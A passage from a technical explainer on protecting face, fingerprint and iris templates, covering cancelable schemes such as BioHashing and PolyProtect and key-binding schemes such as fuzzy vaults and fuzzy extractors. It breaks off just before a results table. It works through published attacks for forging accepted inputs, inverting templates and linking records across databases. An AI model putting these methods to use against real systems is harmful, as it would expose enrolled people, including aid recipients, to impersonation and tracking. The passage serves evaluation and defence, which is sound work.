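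A smart card can do the same if it does the comparison itself, which the industry calls *match-on-card*. A card that only stores its template and hands it to a reader gives weaker protection, because anyone who controls the reader can copy the template.

The hardware has to decrypt the template as well, but it does so where ordinary software cannot read it. Its security therefore depends on the chip's design and the maker's updates. It does not stop attacks at the camera that use a mask or adversarial glasses. The bank also has to trust the phone's match result and the enrolment behind it. Somebody who knows the phone's passcode may be able to enrol a second face.

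Separate phones also cannot search for a person among a million others or check whether someone has enrolled twice under different names. Border agencies, police forces, and shops or offices whose visitors carry no card need a central collection for that. These operators have to protect the templates themselves.

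## Protecting templates by transforming them

An operator who needs a central collection can store a distorted version of each template and compare only distorted versions, an approach called *cancelable biometrics*. At enrolment, the system applies a transformation T, controlled by a key k, to the template x, and stores only u = T(x, k). At login, it transforms the probe with the same key and compares the result with u. If a thief copies u, the operator picks a new key and enrols the person again. The key may be on the user's phone, a card or a separate server.

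The transformation has to keep similar templates similar but destroy enough information that nobody can recover x from u. Most of the schemes below do better on one of these requirements by doing worse on the other.

Ratha, Connell and Bolle of IBM proposed the idea in 2001, and Ratha and colleagues published several ways of distorting a fingerprint in 2007. In the simplest, the software divides the print into cells and uses the key to decide where to move the minutiae in each cell. Several cells may share a destination, so a thief who finds a minutia in cell 9 cannot tell whether it came from cell 3 or cell 12. However, a minutia near the edge of a cell may fall in that cell at enrolment and in the next one at login, which can move it far from where it should be. Another version avoids these jumps by moving the minutiae smoothly, as if the sheet they lie on had been crumpled.

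Jin, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *Ranking Based Locality Sensitive Hashing Enabled Cancelable Biometrics*, warn that many-to-one functions of this kind can fail if the designer chooses poor parameters or the attacker holds several protected templates of one person. If a second template, made with another key, shows that the same minutia came from cell 3 or cell 7, only cell 3 fits both templates.

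Distorting a face photograph before it reaches a neural network works less well. *Biometric Template Protection for Neural-Network-based Face Recognition Systems* describes an experiment in which researchers warped photographs with a different key for each user. At some settings the network was insensitive to the warping, as it would be to a change of expression, and the researchers advised against the method. Most later schemes transform the embedding instead.

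### BioHashing

*BioHashing* turns an embedding into a string of bits. A random number generator, started with the user's key, produces q vectors of length 1 that are at right angles to one another. The software multiplies the embedding x by each vector rᵢ, number by number, adds up the products, and keeps only the sign of the result:

bᵢ = 1 if rᵢ · x ≥ 0, otherwise 0

Some versions use a cut-off other than 0. In the earlier bank example, suppose the woman's key gives r₁ = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), r₂ = (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and r₃ = (1/3, −2/3, 2/3).

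| Embedding | r₁ · x | r₂ · x | r₃ · x | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's reference (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.93 | −0.13 | −0.33 | 100 |
| Woman's probe (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.93 | −0.33 | −0.13 | 100 |
| Stranger's probe (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 111 |

The system counts the bits that differ. The woman's two codes are identical, and the stranger's code differs from hers in two bits out of three.

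The share of bits that differ is more predictable in longer codes. For a random vector, the chance that two embeddings get different bits is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The woman's embeddings are 16 degrees apart, so about 9% of their bits would differ. The stranger's embedding is 61 degrees from her reference, so about 34% would differ.

### When the attacker has the key

The 34% figure applies when the stranger uses the woman's key. Normally the stranger has a different key, and codes made with unrelated keys differ in about half their bits, whoever the people are. With 128-bit codes, the stranger's code would differ from the woman's in about 64 bits with a separate key and 44 with hers. The code from her own probe would differ in 12.

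When a test gives each person a separate key, the keys help tell people apart as well as the faces. Such a test would show almost perfect accuracy even if everybody had the same face. Kong and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that the zero error rates reported for early BioHashing systems depended on nobody losing, sharing or stealing a key. The *stolen-key test* removes this advantage by letting every impostor use the victim's key. Jin and colleagues describe the difference between the two tests as huge for schemes like BioHashing, and consider it unrealistic to assume that keys stay secret. A buyer should compare the stolen-key result, not the normal one, with the accuracy of the unprotected recogniser.

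A thief who has both the code and the key does not need a similar face. The thief can compute an embedding with exactly the right code by adding the key's vectors that correspond to a 1 and subtracting those that correspond to a 0. For the woman's code 100, the result is r₁ − r₂ − r₃ = (1, 1, −1). Its cosine with her real reference is 0.81, so it would also pass the bank's original threshold of 0.7 in an unprotected system.

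With random vectors, this sum typically has a cosine of about 0.8 × √(q/n) with the true embedding of n numbers. For n = 512, the cosine is about 0.40 with q = 128 bits, 0.56 with 256 and 0.80 with 512. Many recognisers accept two embeddings as a match at a cosine of 0.34. The attacker can also pass the recovered embedding to a template inversion network to get an image of a face.

The sum is a simple case of the pseudo-inverse attack, which *On the Risk of Cancelable Biometrics* (2019) lists among the known weaknesses of BioHashing. Other attackers try to find an input the system will accept by repeatedly improving their guesses. *A Genetic Algorithm Enabled Similarity-Based Attack on Cancellable Biometrics* (2019) found that longer codes gave better accuracy but let more forged inputs through, as expected from the formula. Very short codes are also insecure, because an attacker can guess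 them by brute force.

*MLP-Hash* (2022) replaces BioHashing's single projection with a small neural network whose random weights depend on the key. An attacker can no longer reverse the code with a simple sum, but one who knows the weights can still search for an input that produces the stolen code.

A thief with both the template and the key can also transform other people's faces on a private computer until one matches, and no transformation can prevent this. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, this takes about 10,000 faces on average, and no lockout limits the number of attempts.

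### Index-of-maximum hashing

Jin and colleagues designed *index-of-maximum hashing* (IoM) to be harder to reverse. The software multiplies the template by each vector in a random group and records which vector gave the largest result, but not the size of any result. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ above formed one group, the woman's reference and probe would both give 1, and the stranger's would give 2. The system usually uses 300 groups of 16 vectors and compares the resulting codes by the share of positions in which they agree.

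A second version shuffles the template's numbers instead of using random vectors. It puts the numbers in two different orders, keeps the first 128 from each, multiplies the two lists position by position, and records the position of the largest product. It repeats this 600 times with different shuffles.

For fingerprint templates of 299 numbers, Jin and colleagues estimated that a thief with the code and the key would need 2⁴² operations to find an input that passes the first version, and 2²⁵² for the second. Atighehchi, Ghammam and colleagues (2019), in *A Cryptanalysis of Two Cancelable Biometric Schemes based on Index-of-Max Hashing*, found such inputs for both versions in seconds on a desktop computer.

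Their attack on the first version needs only standard linear programming. If the code for a group is 5, the fifth vector gave a result at least as large as those of the other 15, which gives 15 inequalities. The 300 groups give 4,500 inequalities in 299 unknowns. Any solution has the same code as the victim's fingerprint, so it passes at any threshold.

The solution need not resemble the original template. Recovering the exact template would still take about 2³⁴³³ operations, which is infeasible. Jin and colleagues therefore had reasonable grounds for calling the scheme irreversible in this narrow sense, but a login does not require the exact template.

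Renewing the key did not fully solve the problem. Atighehchi and colleagues took inputs computed from old templates and tried them against new templates of the same 100 people, made with new keys that the attacker also knew. The codes agreed in 44.6% of positions on average and 17.7% in the attacker's worst case. They report a 100% success rate at thresholds of 1% and 6%, but with 16 vectors in a group, unrelated codes agree in about 6.25% of positions by chance, so a system with those thresholds would accept most strangers too. The average agreement is better evidence because it is seven times the chance level, which shows that the forged input retains much of the victim's fingerprint.

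Combining templates improved the forgery. With four old templates and their keys, the average agreement rose to 56% and the worst case to 38%. The researchers also reconstructed an input from each of two templates and compared the inputs to decide whether both templates came from the same person. They were right 97% of the time for the first version and 83% for the second, compared with 50% for guessing.

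*Interpretable security analysis of cancellable biometrics using constrained-optimized similarity-based attack* (2020) attacks IoM similarly, by turning the code into constraints on a search, and also applies the method to BioHashing.

### Bloom filters

A *Bloom filter* is a row of bits that records which values occur in a set. To protect an iris code, the software arranges it as a grid, cuts the grid into blocks and reads each column in a block as a binary number. For each number, it sets the bit at that position in the filter to 1. Suppose a block has the columns 101, 011, 101 and 000, which are the numbers 5, 3, 5 and 0. The filter then has ones at positions 0, 3 and 5, and reads 10010100.

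The filter discards the order of the columns and how often each occurs, so many different blocks give the same filter. Discarding the order also makes the comparison tolerant of a tilted head, which shifts the columns sideways.

The key is a string of bits that the software combines with every column by XOR, which flips a column's bit wherever the key has a 1. With the key 110, the columns above become 3, 5, 3 and 6, and the filter becomes 00010110, which still has three ones. A different key moves the ones but never changes their number, so a thief can link two records by comparing their counts block by block.

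Jin and colleagues report that Hermans and colleagues linked protected templates that had been made from the same iris code with different keys. According to the same analysis, recovering a key takes between 4 and 256 attempts, and finding a false match takes 2²⁵, or about 34 million. Bringer and colleagues also linked templates made from two separate scans of the same eye. They found that a short key can be broken by brute force, while a longer one reduces accuracy.

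### PolyProtect

*PolyProtect* transforms face embeddings with polynomials. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel (2021), who introduced it in *Towards Protecting Face Embeddings in Mobile Face Verification Scenarios*, wanted a scheme that would withstand an attacker who knows everything, including the key. Each user's key consists of five coefficients C, which are different whole numbers between −50 and 50 other than 0, and five exponents E, which are the numbers 1 to 5 in random order. The software turns five neighbouring numbers of the embedding into one:

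p₁ = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + c₃v₃^e₃ + c₄v₄^e₄ + c₅v₅^e₅

Take V = (0.1, −0.2, 0.3, 0.05, −0.1), C = (10, −20, 30, 5, −40) and E = (1, 3, 2, 5, 4):

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| 10 × 0.1 | 1 |
| −20 × (−0.2)³ | 0.16 |
| 30 × 0.3² | 2.7 |
| 5 × 0.05⁵ | 0.0000016 |
| −40 × (−0.1)⁴ | −0.004 |
| Sum | about 3.856 |

Many other groups of five numbers would give 3.856. The fourth number hardly affects the result, so nobody could recover it from p₁ alone.

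The *overlap* is how many numbers each group shares with the next. The second group starts at v₆ with an overlap of 0 and at v₂ with an overlap of 4. If the overlap is 4 and v₆ is 0.2, the second result is about −2.529. The fourth number contributes 0.075 to that result because its exponent is now 2 instead of 5. More overlap preserves more information, which improves recognition but also helps a thief.

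Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel measured both effects on 128-number embeddings from phone and laptop videos. To invert a template, they gave the key to a standard equation solver, which started from up to 100 guesses at plausible embeddings. They counted an inversion as successful if the result matched the original embedding in an unprotected system. The table gives their results for FaceNet at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000.

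| Overlap | Numbers stored | Genuine pairs accepted | Templates inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 128 | 99.62% | – |
| 0 | 26 | 96.70% | 0% |
| 1 | 32 | 98.88% | 0% |
| 2 | 42 | 99.59% | 1% |
| 3 | 63 | 99.78% | 15% |
| 4 | 124 | 99.87% | 95% |

At overlaps of 3 and 4, the system protected by PolyProtect is slightly more accurate than the unprotected one. The extra accuracy comes from the keys, as in BioHashing. In the stolen-key test, the acceptance rate at an overlap of 3 fell only modestly, to about 98%, so most of PolyProtect's accuracy comes from the face.

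The solver succeeded more often when it had several templates of the same person. At an overlap of 2, one template gives 42 equations for 128 unknowns, and four give 168. About 90% of inversions succeeded with nine or ten templates at an overlap of 2, with four or five at an overlap of 3, and with one or two at an overlap of 4. At overlaps of 0 and 1, ten templates were not enough to reach that rate. All ten templates in the experiment came from the same embedding, so taking a new photograph at each enrolment should weaken the attack. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel recommended an overlap of 2 as the best compromise.

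### A better solver

That recommendation did not last. In *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026) noticed that the old solver minimised the Euclidean distance to the stolen template, although the test of success used cosine similarity. Their attack minimises cosine distance instead, so it only has to find the embedding's direction, not its length.

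They tested it on 512-number embeddings from two current recognisers, iResNet100 and EdgeFace, and three sets of pictures: studio photographs, phone videos and infrared videos of drivers. They also tried a defence called *key selection*, in which the software picks a random key and attacks the resulting template with the new solver. If the attack succeeds, even at a very lenient FMR of 20%, the software discards the key and tries another until the attack fails. The table gives the share of templates inverted, as a range over the six combinations of recogniser and picture set.

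| Overlap | Random keys, FMR 1 in 1,000 | Selected keys, FMR 1 in 1,000 | Random keys, FMR 1 in 10,000 | Selected keys, FMR 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.5–96.3% | 0–3.4% | 10.5–81.7% | 0–0.3% |
| 1 | 93.5–98.6% | 0–2.0% | 59.3–97.6% | 0–0.3% |
| 2 | 95.6–98.9% | 0.1–3.7% | 92.6–98.4% | 0–0.9% |
| 3 | 97.9–100% | 0.4–4.4% | 97.5–99.6% | 0–0.9% |

With random keys and the overlap of 2 recommended in 2021, the attacker now recovers a usable embedding more than 90% of the time. The embeddings were different and the solver's starting guesses came from the people under attack, so the new distance doesn't account for all of the rise from 1%. But cosine distance clearly did better when the researchers ran one solver with both distances on the same templates.

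The small size of the numbers in an embedding may explain why random keys are so weak. In an embedding of 512 numbers with length 1, a typical number has a magnitude of about 0.044, and its square is about 0.002. If the coefficients are equal, the term with exponent 1 is therefore about 23 times as large as the term with exponent 2, and the remaining terms are smaller still. The protected template is then little more than a scaled copy of some of the embedding's numbers. At an overlap of 0, it contains a fifth of them, which gives a typical cosine of 0.45 with the whole embedding. At an overlap of 3, it contains half, which gives 0.71.

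Key selection causes genuine users to be rejected more often. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and an overlap of 0, the false non-match rate rose from 0.4–7.5% with random keys to 13.8–30.7% with selected ones. At an overlap of 3, it rose from 0.1–2.0% to 1.5–13.7%. Since selected keys resist inversion about equally well at every overlap from 0 to 3, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues now recommend 3. At an overlap of 4, the search did not find a suitable key for everyone. With the recommended overlap, the false non-match rate stayed below NIST's recommended maximum of 5% on the studio photographs and phone videos, but not on the drivers. Every person had a separate key in these tests, so the rates would probably be worse if keys leaked.

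The search is slow. At an overlap of 3, it discarded an average of 442 keys per person for iResNet100 and took about 30 minutes. A less strict version took 13 minutes and raised the inversion rate on the studio photographs from 0.03% to 0.24%, at an FMR of 1 in 10,000.

An operator should also scale embeddings to length 1 before applying PolyProtect. Raw iResNet100 embeddings contain numbers as large as 4, and raising these to the fifth power exaggerates small differences between photographs. At an overlap of 0 and an FMR of 1 in 1,000, the system rejected 53.3% of genuine studio pairs without scaling and 0.3% with it.

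The low inversion rates for selected keys need to be tested against a different solver. The defence keeps only the keys that defeat one particular solver, and the final experiment attacked the templates with that same solver from new starting points. An adaptive attacker would write a different one, perhaps using knowledge of what face embeddings look like. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that their attack is only the strongest found so far, and the 2021 results show how quickly a stronger one can appear.

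### One key for everybody

The two 2026 studies belong to a project on distributing humanitarian aid, where an agency wants to know whether somebody has registered twice. In *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings*, Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026) found that about 90% of repeat registrations went unnoticed when each had a new key. With a single key for the whole system, the agency could detect duplicates about as well as with unprotected embeddings, at least when it chose the key at random.

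But random keys are easy to invert, and a selected key might protect only the person the software chose it for. The study therefore tried three ways of finding one key that works for everyone. The first reuses a key that the software selected for one enrolled person. The second runs the selection on random lists of numbers instead of faces. The third builds a new key from coefficient-exponent pairs found in good keys. The table gives inversion rates at an overlap of 3, over the same six combinations.

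| Source of the key | Inverted, FMR 1 in 1,000 | Inverted, FMR 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One random key for all | 91.3–100% | 89.7–100% |
| A selected key for each person | 0–2.2% | 0–0.2% |
| One key, borrowed from one person | 0.5–3.4% | 0–0.2% |
| One key, selected on random numbers | 0.1–1.1% | 0% |
| One key, assembled from good pairs | 2.1–10.1% | 0.1–1.1% |

Against this solver, one key can be enough. Selecting it on random numbers gave the lowest inversion rates. This method is also the most practical, because the agency can do the slow search before anybody enrols. Assembled keys did worse, probably because nobody had tested the complete combinations.

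In the good keys, the coefficient for exponent 1 was always small, and the one for exponent 2 was large. With coefficients of 1 and 50, a typical squared term is about twice the size of the linear one, and squaring a number hides its sign. This fits the explanation above for why random keys fail. Good keys are scarce. A 48-hour search at the strictest setting found 104.

A shared key has drawbacks that the inversion rates do not measure. Accuracy was slightly lower than with keys selected for each person, because a shared key does not help to tell people apart. In effect, the system always operates under the conditions of the stolen-key test. If the key leaks, anyone with a copy of the database and a photograph of a refugee can transform the photograph and check whether that person is enrolled. To replace the key, the agency must then photograph everybody again, unless it has kept the original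 pictures or embeddings.

### Protections learned by neural networks

A developer can train a network to produce protected templates instead of specifying the transformation by hand. *Biometric Template Protection for Neural-Network-based Face Recognition Systems*, which covers work up to 2021, divides these schemes into two groups.

In one group of methods, the developer gives each user a random string of bits and trains the network to output that string for every photograph of the user. The database holds only a cryptographic hash of the string. The advantage is that the hash has no mathematical relation to the face, but the network contains the link between the two, and someone who steals the network may be able to exploit that link. The developer also has to retrain at least part of the network whenever a new person enrols or an old template needs replacing.

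In the other group, the network learns its own protected representation. It needs a key as a second input to make templates renewable. One scheme appends the key to the face features and trains the network so that templates with different keys look unrelated, even if they show the same person. Another uses the key to switch individual neurons on and off, then shuffles the output and flips some of its signs. In principle, the network doesn't need retraining when new users are added, although few researchers had checked how many keys one network can support.

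*BioDeepHash* (2024) combines ideas from both groups. Its network maps a face to a stable code, the software combines the code with an application-specific string, and the database stores a hash of the result. Changing the string renews the template. A thief who has the network and the string can still run a collection of faces through them and look for a matching hash.

Learned schemes are harder to assess than PolyProtect, whose formula gives the equations an attacker has to solve. A network with millions of parameters provides no such starting point. A fair test would assume that the attacker has all the parameters and can look for traces of the face in every layer, but the survey found no study that had done this. Of the 14 learned schemes it compared, six had been tested experimentally for irreversibility and three for unlinkability. The other claims depended on theory or on assumptions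 such as a secret key. Accuracy figures should also be read with care, because many researchers tested their networks on the people they had trained them on. One network's accuracy was one to two orders of magnitude worse on people it had not been trained on.

*Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (2025) proposes using no separate template protection. The developer trains several equally good recognisers, and after a theft the operator moves the affected people to another one. This makes templates renewable, but the reconstructions from ArcFace templates contradict the paper's further claim that a network's many non-linear layers make it difficult to recover an identity from a template. Unlinkability is also doubtful, because an attacker can convert one recogniser's embeddings into another's, as the adapter for Arc2Face does.

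## Protecting templates by binding a secret key to them

Two similar photographs of one face must produce similar transformed templates, and most of the attacks above exploit that similarity. A *biometric cryptosystem* instead produces a secret key, which is either exactly right or wrong. At enrolment, the software picks a random key, combines it with the template and stores the result as *helper data*, together with a hash of the key. At login, the software can recover the key from the helper data if the new sample is similar enough to the enrolled one. It then checks the key against the hash, as a website checks a password. The database holds neither the template nor the key. The recovered key can also decrypt a file or sign a message.

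Rathgeb and Uhl (2011), in *A survey on biometric cryptosystems and cancelable biometrics*, explain that binding a key to a template changes what the error rates mean. The false non-match rate (FNMR) becomes the share of genuine attempts that give a wrong key, and the false match rate (FMR) becomes the share of impostor attempts that give the right one. There is no similarity threshold, so the system's tolerance depends on how many errors the software can correct.

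### How a noisy sample releases an exact key

An *error-correcting code* adds redundancy to a message so the receiver can repair errors. The simplest one repeats each bit three times, and the receiver takes a majority vote in each group of three. Juels and Wattenberg (1999), in *A Fuzzy Commitment Scheme*, used such codes to hide a key using a biometric. The table shows the scheme with a two-bit key. XOR gives a 1 wherever two bits differ.

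| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Random key | 10 |
| Codeword c, with each key bit repeated three times | 111000 |
| Biometric at enrolment, x | 101101 |
| Helper data, c XOR x | 010101 |
| Probe at login, x′ | 100101 |
| Probe XOR helper data | 110000 |
| Key after majority vote | 10 |

The probe differs from the enrolled biometric in the third bit, so the recovered codeword has an error in that bit, which the vote corrects. In general, x′ XOR (c XOR x) is the codeword with an error wherever the two samples differ. If the first two bits had changed instead, the first group would have been 001, and the vote would have given the key 00, whose hash does not match.

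Practical codes are longer and more efficient. Juels and Wattenberg describe a code that turns a 76-bit key into 511 bits and corrects errors in any 85 of them, almost 17%. For a codeword of fixed length, a longer key leaves less redundancy for correcting errors.

They proved that finding the codeword from the stored data is as hard as inverting the hash of a random codeword. For a 76-bit key, that means about 2⁷⁵ guesses on average. The proof assumes that every possible template is equally likely, and they warned that it fails when a biometric's bits are not uniform.

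### Fuzzy vaults for fingerprints

Fuzzy commitment compares bits position by position, which does not suit a fingerprint, because minutiae have no fixed order and some go missing. Juels and Sudan (2002), in *A Fuzzy Vault Scheme*, hide the key in a polynomial instead:

1. The software uses the key as the coefficients of a polynomial p.
2. It writes each minutia as a number a and stores the point (a, p(a)).
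3. It adds many random *chaff points* that do not lie on the polynomial, then sorts or shuffles the whole collection.

Suppose the key is (3, 2), so p(a) = 3 + 2a, and the software keeps only the remainder after division by 11. The minutiae 1, 4, 6 and 10 give the points (1, 5), (4, 0), (6, 4) and (10, 1). The chaff points are (2, 9), (5, 1), (8, 3) and (9, 6). At login, the sensor finds minutiae 1, 4, 6 and 8, which select three genuine points and one chaff point. A Reed-Solomon decoder finds the polynomial that fits most of the selected points, and its coefficients are the key. With t minutiae and k coefficients, standard decoding needs at least (t + k)/2 genuine points, which is three out of four here.

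The chaff protects the key because many wrong polynomials also pass through t of the stored points by chance. Juels and Sudan considered 22 genuine points among about 10,000. They proved a security level of roughly 43 bits when the user must match 18 of the 22. Requiring 20 matches raised the level to 70 bits but allowed only two errors.

A fingerprint has room for far fewer points, since chaff must be far enough from real minutiae for the software to tell them apart. Nandakumar, in *Biometric Matching in Encrypted Domain*, gives a formula for the remaining uncertainty about the fingerprint, where r is the total number of points and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a:

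security in bits = log₂ [ C(r, k) / C(t, k) ]

With 24 genuine points, 200 chaff points and nine coefficients, this comes to about 31 bits, although the key itself has 144 bits if each coefficient is a 16-bit number. The 31-bit figure holds only if the genuine and chaff points are both spread evenly. Real minutiae cluster, so a thief may be able to recognise some of the chaff.

### How much secrecy the helper data leaves

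A thief who reads the helper data 010101 in the first example knows that the biometric is 010101, 010010, 101010 or 101101, one string for each codeword. Before the theft, 64 strings were possible, so the helper data reveals four of the six bits of information about the biometric.

Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, turned this reasoning into a general theory. They measure secrecy by *min-entropy*, which depends only on the attacker's best single guess:

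H∞(W) = −log₂ (probability of the most likely value of W)

If the most common template belongs to one person in 1,024, the min-entropy is 10 bits, however rare the other templates are. When the thief also sees helper data, the definition averages the best guess's chance of success over all possible helper data before taking the logarithm.

They define two tools:

- A *secure sketch* stores data s about a template w. Anyone with s and a sample within a set distance t of w can recover w exactly. For a thief who has only s, at least a stated amount of min-entropy remains.
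- A *fuzzy extractor* turns w into a key R and public helper data P. Any sample within distance t reproduces R from P. To somebody who sees only P, R looks almost uniformly random, with a deviation of at most ε.

The helper data of fuzzy commitment is a secure sketch. For a code that turns k bits into n, and a template with m bits of min-entropy, Dodis and colleagues proved that

remaining min-entropy ≥ m − (n − k)

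In the six-bit example, that is 6 − (6 − 2) = 2 bits, which matches the four candidates. A fuzzy extractor then hashes the recovered template into a nearly uniform key, which costs more entropy:

key length = m − (n − k) − 2 log₂(1/ε) + 2

Suppose templates of 511 bits have 480 bits of min-entropy, and the operator uses the code with a 76-bit key. At least 45 bits of min-entropy remain. If the key may deviate from uniform by at most one in a million, the theorem allows a key of only seven bits.

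Irises are much further from uniform. Nandakumar cites two estimates for a 2,048-bit iris code. One is 245 degrees of freedom, and the other is 0.469 bits of entropy per bit, or about 960 bits in total. A code that binds a 140-bit key to 2,048 bits may leak up to 1,908 bits, so the theorem guarantees nothing under either estimate. This does not prove that an attack exists. *Iris Biometric Security Challenges and Possible Solutions* (Itkis, Chandar and colleagues, 2015) likewise concludes that the standard proof gives no assurance for many biometrics that identify people well.

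Protocol designers still build on fuzzy extractors. *Efficient cross-domain multi-factor authentication* (2026) uses one to derive keys from fingerprints, irises or gait. The security argument for such a system depends on the min-entropy, so a buyer should ask how its designers measured it.

### Results on irises and fingerprints

In the best-known experiment, Hao, Anderson and Daugman (2005, *Combining cryptography with biometrics effectively*) bound keys of up to 140 bits to iris codes, using ten samples from each of 70 eyes. They recovered the correct key in 99.5% of genuine attempts, an FNMR of about 0.5%. A single bit of an iris code is only about 90% reliable, according to the University of Cambridge's *Extracting Stable Crypto Keys and Pointers from IrisCodes*, so the scheme had to correct many errors. It used two error-correcting codes in sequence, a Hadamard code for scattered errors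 and a Reed-Solomon code for damaged stretches, such as those behind an eyelash.

The test was too small to establish a very low FMR. Its 700 samples allow at most 241,500 comparisons between different eyes, so even if none of these had released a key, the true FMR could still be about 1 in 80,000. The test also used favourable images. A later scheme by Bringer and colleagues bound keys of only 40 bits but was tested on poorer iris images, and Rathgeb and Uhl consider that evaluation more meaningful.

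Template protection reduces accuracy more for fingerprints than for irises. Nandakumar reports that on one public benchmark, seven unprotected algorithms had equal error rates below 0.2%, while the best algorithm with any template protection had a rate of 1.54%. Rathgeb and Uhl give two reasons for such losses. The software has no access to the enrolled template, so it cannot align the new print with it, and it must also round the measurements more coarsely. Alignment is less of a problem for irises because a tilted head only shifts the code sideways, and the software can try each shift.

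### Why the key is weaker than its length

A thief does not have to guess a 140-bit key. Any biometric close enough to the victim's will release it, and biometric bits are correlated, so there are far fewer plausible biometrics than the length of the template suggests. Nandakumar gives a formula for fuzzy commitment in which I is the number of independent bits and ρ the share of errors that the code corrects:

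security in bits = I − log₂ C(I, ρI)

For an iris code with 245 independent bits and a code that corrects 27% of them, the result is about 43 bits.

The FMR sets a simpler limit. As with a transformed template whose key has leaked, a thief with the helper data and the hash can try other people's faces offline until one works, which takes about 1/FMR attempts on average:

effective key strength ≤ log₂(1/FMR)

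At an FMR of 1 in a million, this is log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, even if the key is 128 or 256 bits long. The last column is based on 0.9 milliseconds per attempt, the login time of a recent face scheme.

| FMR | Highest effective strength | Average time to find a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | 4.6 bits | 0.02 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 bits | 9 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 bits | 15 minutes |
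| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 30 bits | 10 days |

A face generator can supply the thief with enough faces. Juels and Sudan similarly noted that a vault used to find a compatible stranger has less than 33 bits of security if it should open for at least one of six billion people.

The true strength can be well below this limit. Itkis and colleagues point out that developers have optimised biometrics for FMR and FNMR, which are poor measures of whether a biometric is fit for deriving keys. The FMR measures how often strangers' samples match when they make no use of the helper data, whereas a thief can study that data first.

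An operator can raise the limit in several ways, each with a drawback. A deliberately slow hash adds about 3.3 bits for every tenfold increase in login time. Requiring two independent fingers, each with an FMR of 1 in a million, would give up to 40 bits, but if each finger fails 2% of the time, about 4% of genuine logins would fail. A password or smart card adds a secret that does not depend on the body. Hao and colleagues kept the helper data on a smart card, so a thief would need both the card and the user's eye.

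### Guessing from uneven bits

A thief who has the helper data can guess the key more easily when one value of a biometric bit is more common than the other. Suppose that 70% of people have a 1 at each position in the six-bit example. The first three bits of the helper data are 010, so the biometric starts with 101 if the first key bit is 1, and with 010 if it is 0. The probability of 101 is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.147, and that of 010 is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.063. The thief should therefore guess 1, which is right 70% of the time. By the same calculation, the thief should guess 0 for the second key bit. The combined guess, 10, is right 49% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

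The structure of the code also helps the thief, who can study each group of bits separately. Guessing 20 groups of seven bits together could take 2¹⁴⁰ attempts, but guessing them one at a time takes at most 20 × 128 = 2,560 if the thief can tell when each group is right. *Statistical attack against fuzzy commitment scheme* describes an attack on this type of system.

A designer can keep only bits that are reliable and evenly distributed, but this shortens the template, so it can hide less. Rathgeb and Uhl describe a fingerprint scheme by Teoh and Kim that first mixes the features with a random matrix from the user's token. The token must be stored securely, so the protection again depends on a second secret.

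### Comparing several records of one person

The theory of Dodis and colleagues covers a single enrolment. They state that it does not cover an attacker who changes the helper data or sees several sets of it from related samples.

Two fuzzy commitments are easy to link if both use the same *linear* code, one in which the XOR of two codewords is always another codeword. Most practical codes are linear. Suppose the person in the six-bit example enrols elsewhere with the sample 100101 and the key 01. The codeword is 000111 and the helper data 100010. The thief combines the two records:

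010101 XOR 100010 = 110111

This is one bit away from the codeword 111111 because the two biometric samples differ in one bit. In such a short code, unrelated records often come equally close. With the 511-bit code, the XOR of two unrelated records would be within 85 bits of a codeword in fewer than one in 10³⁰ pairs if the records' bits were random. For two records of the same person, it is that close whenever the samples differ in at most 85 bits. The thief also learns the XOR of the two keys, here 11, so if one key leaks, the thief can compute the other.

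Shuffling the template bits in a different order for each database stops this simple addition. The shuffle takes almost no computation and doesn't have to be kept secret, but it adds no entropy. Nandakumar notes that unlinkability often depends on a second factor that the thief doesn't have.

A thief learns even more from several vaults of the same finger, because the genuine minutiae recur and the chaff does not. If two vaults each contain 24 genuine and 200 chaff points, the software distinguishes 10,000 positions, and the prints line up perfectly, about 200 × 200 / 10,000 = 4 chaff points would coincide by chance. If 20 genuine minutiae also appear in both vaults, the thief has 24 candidates, of which 20 are genuine. Nine genuine points determine the polynomial, and nine candidates chosen at random are all genuine about once in eight attempts, compared with the earlier estimate of about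 two billion attempts (31 bits) for one vault.

Dodis and colleagues designed a vault without chaff. The software builds the polynomial that is zero at every minutia, (z − a₁)(z − a₂)…, and stores only its highest coefficients. At login, it uses the new minutiae to reconstruct the rest. The record is much smaller, and a thief has no chaff to filter out. The entropy loss is the number of differences tolerated times log₂ of the number of possible minutiae. With 65,536 possible minutiae, tolerating each difference reduces the entropy by 16 bits, and replacing one minutia with another counts as two differences. The scheme is deterministic, so identical sets of minutiae give identical records, and it needs a separate defence against linking.

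### Fuzzy extractors for faces

Most of these schemes take bits or sets as input, but face embeddings are lists of real numbers. *Biometric Template Protection for Neural-Network-based Face Recognition Systems* lists four groups of work that nevertheless applied fuzzy commitment or fuzzy vaults to faces. Two of the four tested irreversibility experimentally, and one tested unlinkability.

Newer schemes use a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, as the code and correct errors by rounding to the nearest grid point. One such scheme, Facial-FE, stores the offset between the embedding and its grid point. On a one-dimensional grid of multiples of 100, the value 745 rounds to 700, and the stored offset of 45 reveals its last two digits. If the value rounds to zero, the offset reveals all of it because the offset is the value itself.

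Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025), in *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, found that this happens often with real faces. In one version of Facial-FE, most of the grid coordinates were zero. The researchers trained an image generator, PIPE, on pictures of 9,177 people to rebuild faces from the offsets, and tested it on 1,000 others. The table gives their results for FaceNet embeddings on CelebA. The last column is the share of rebuilt faces that unprotected FaceNet matched to the original photograph.

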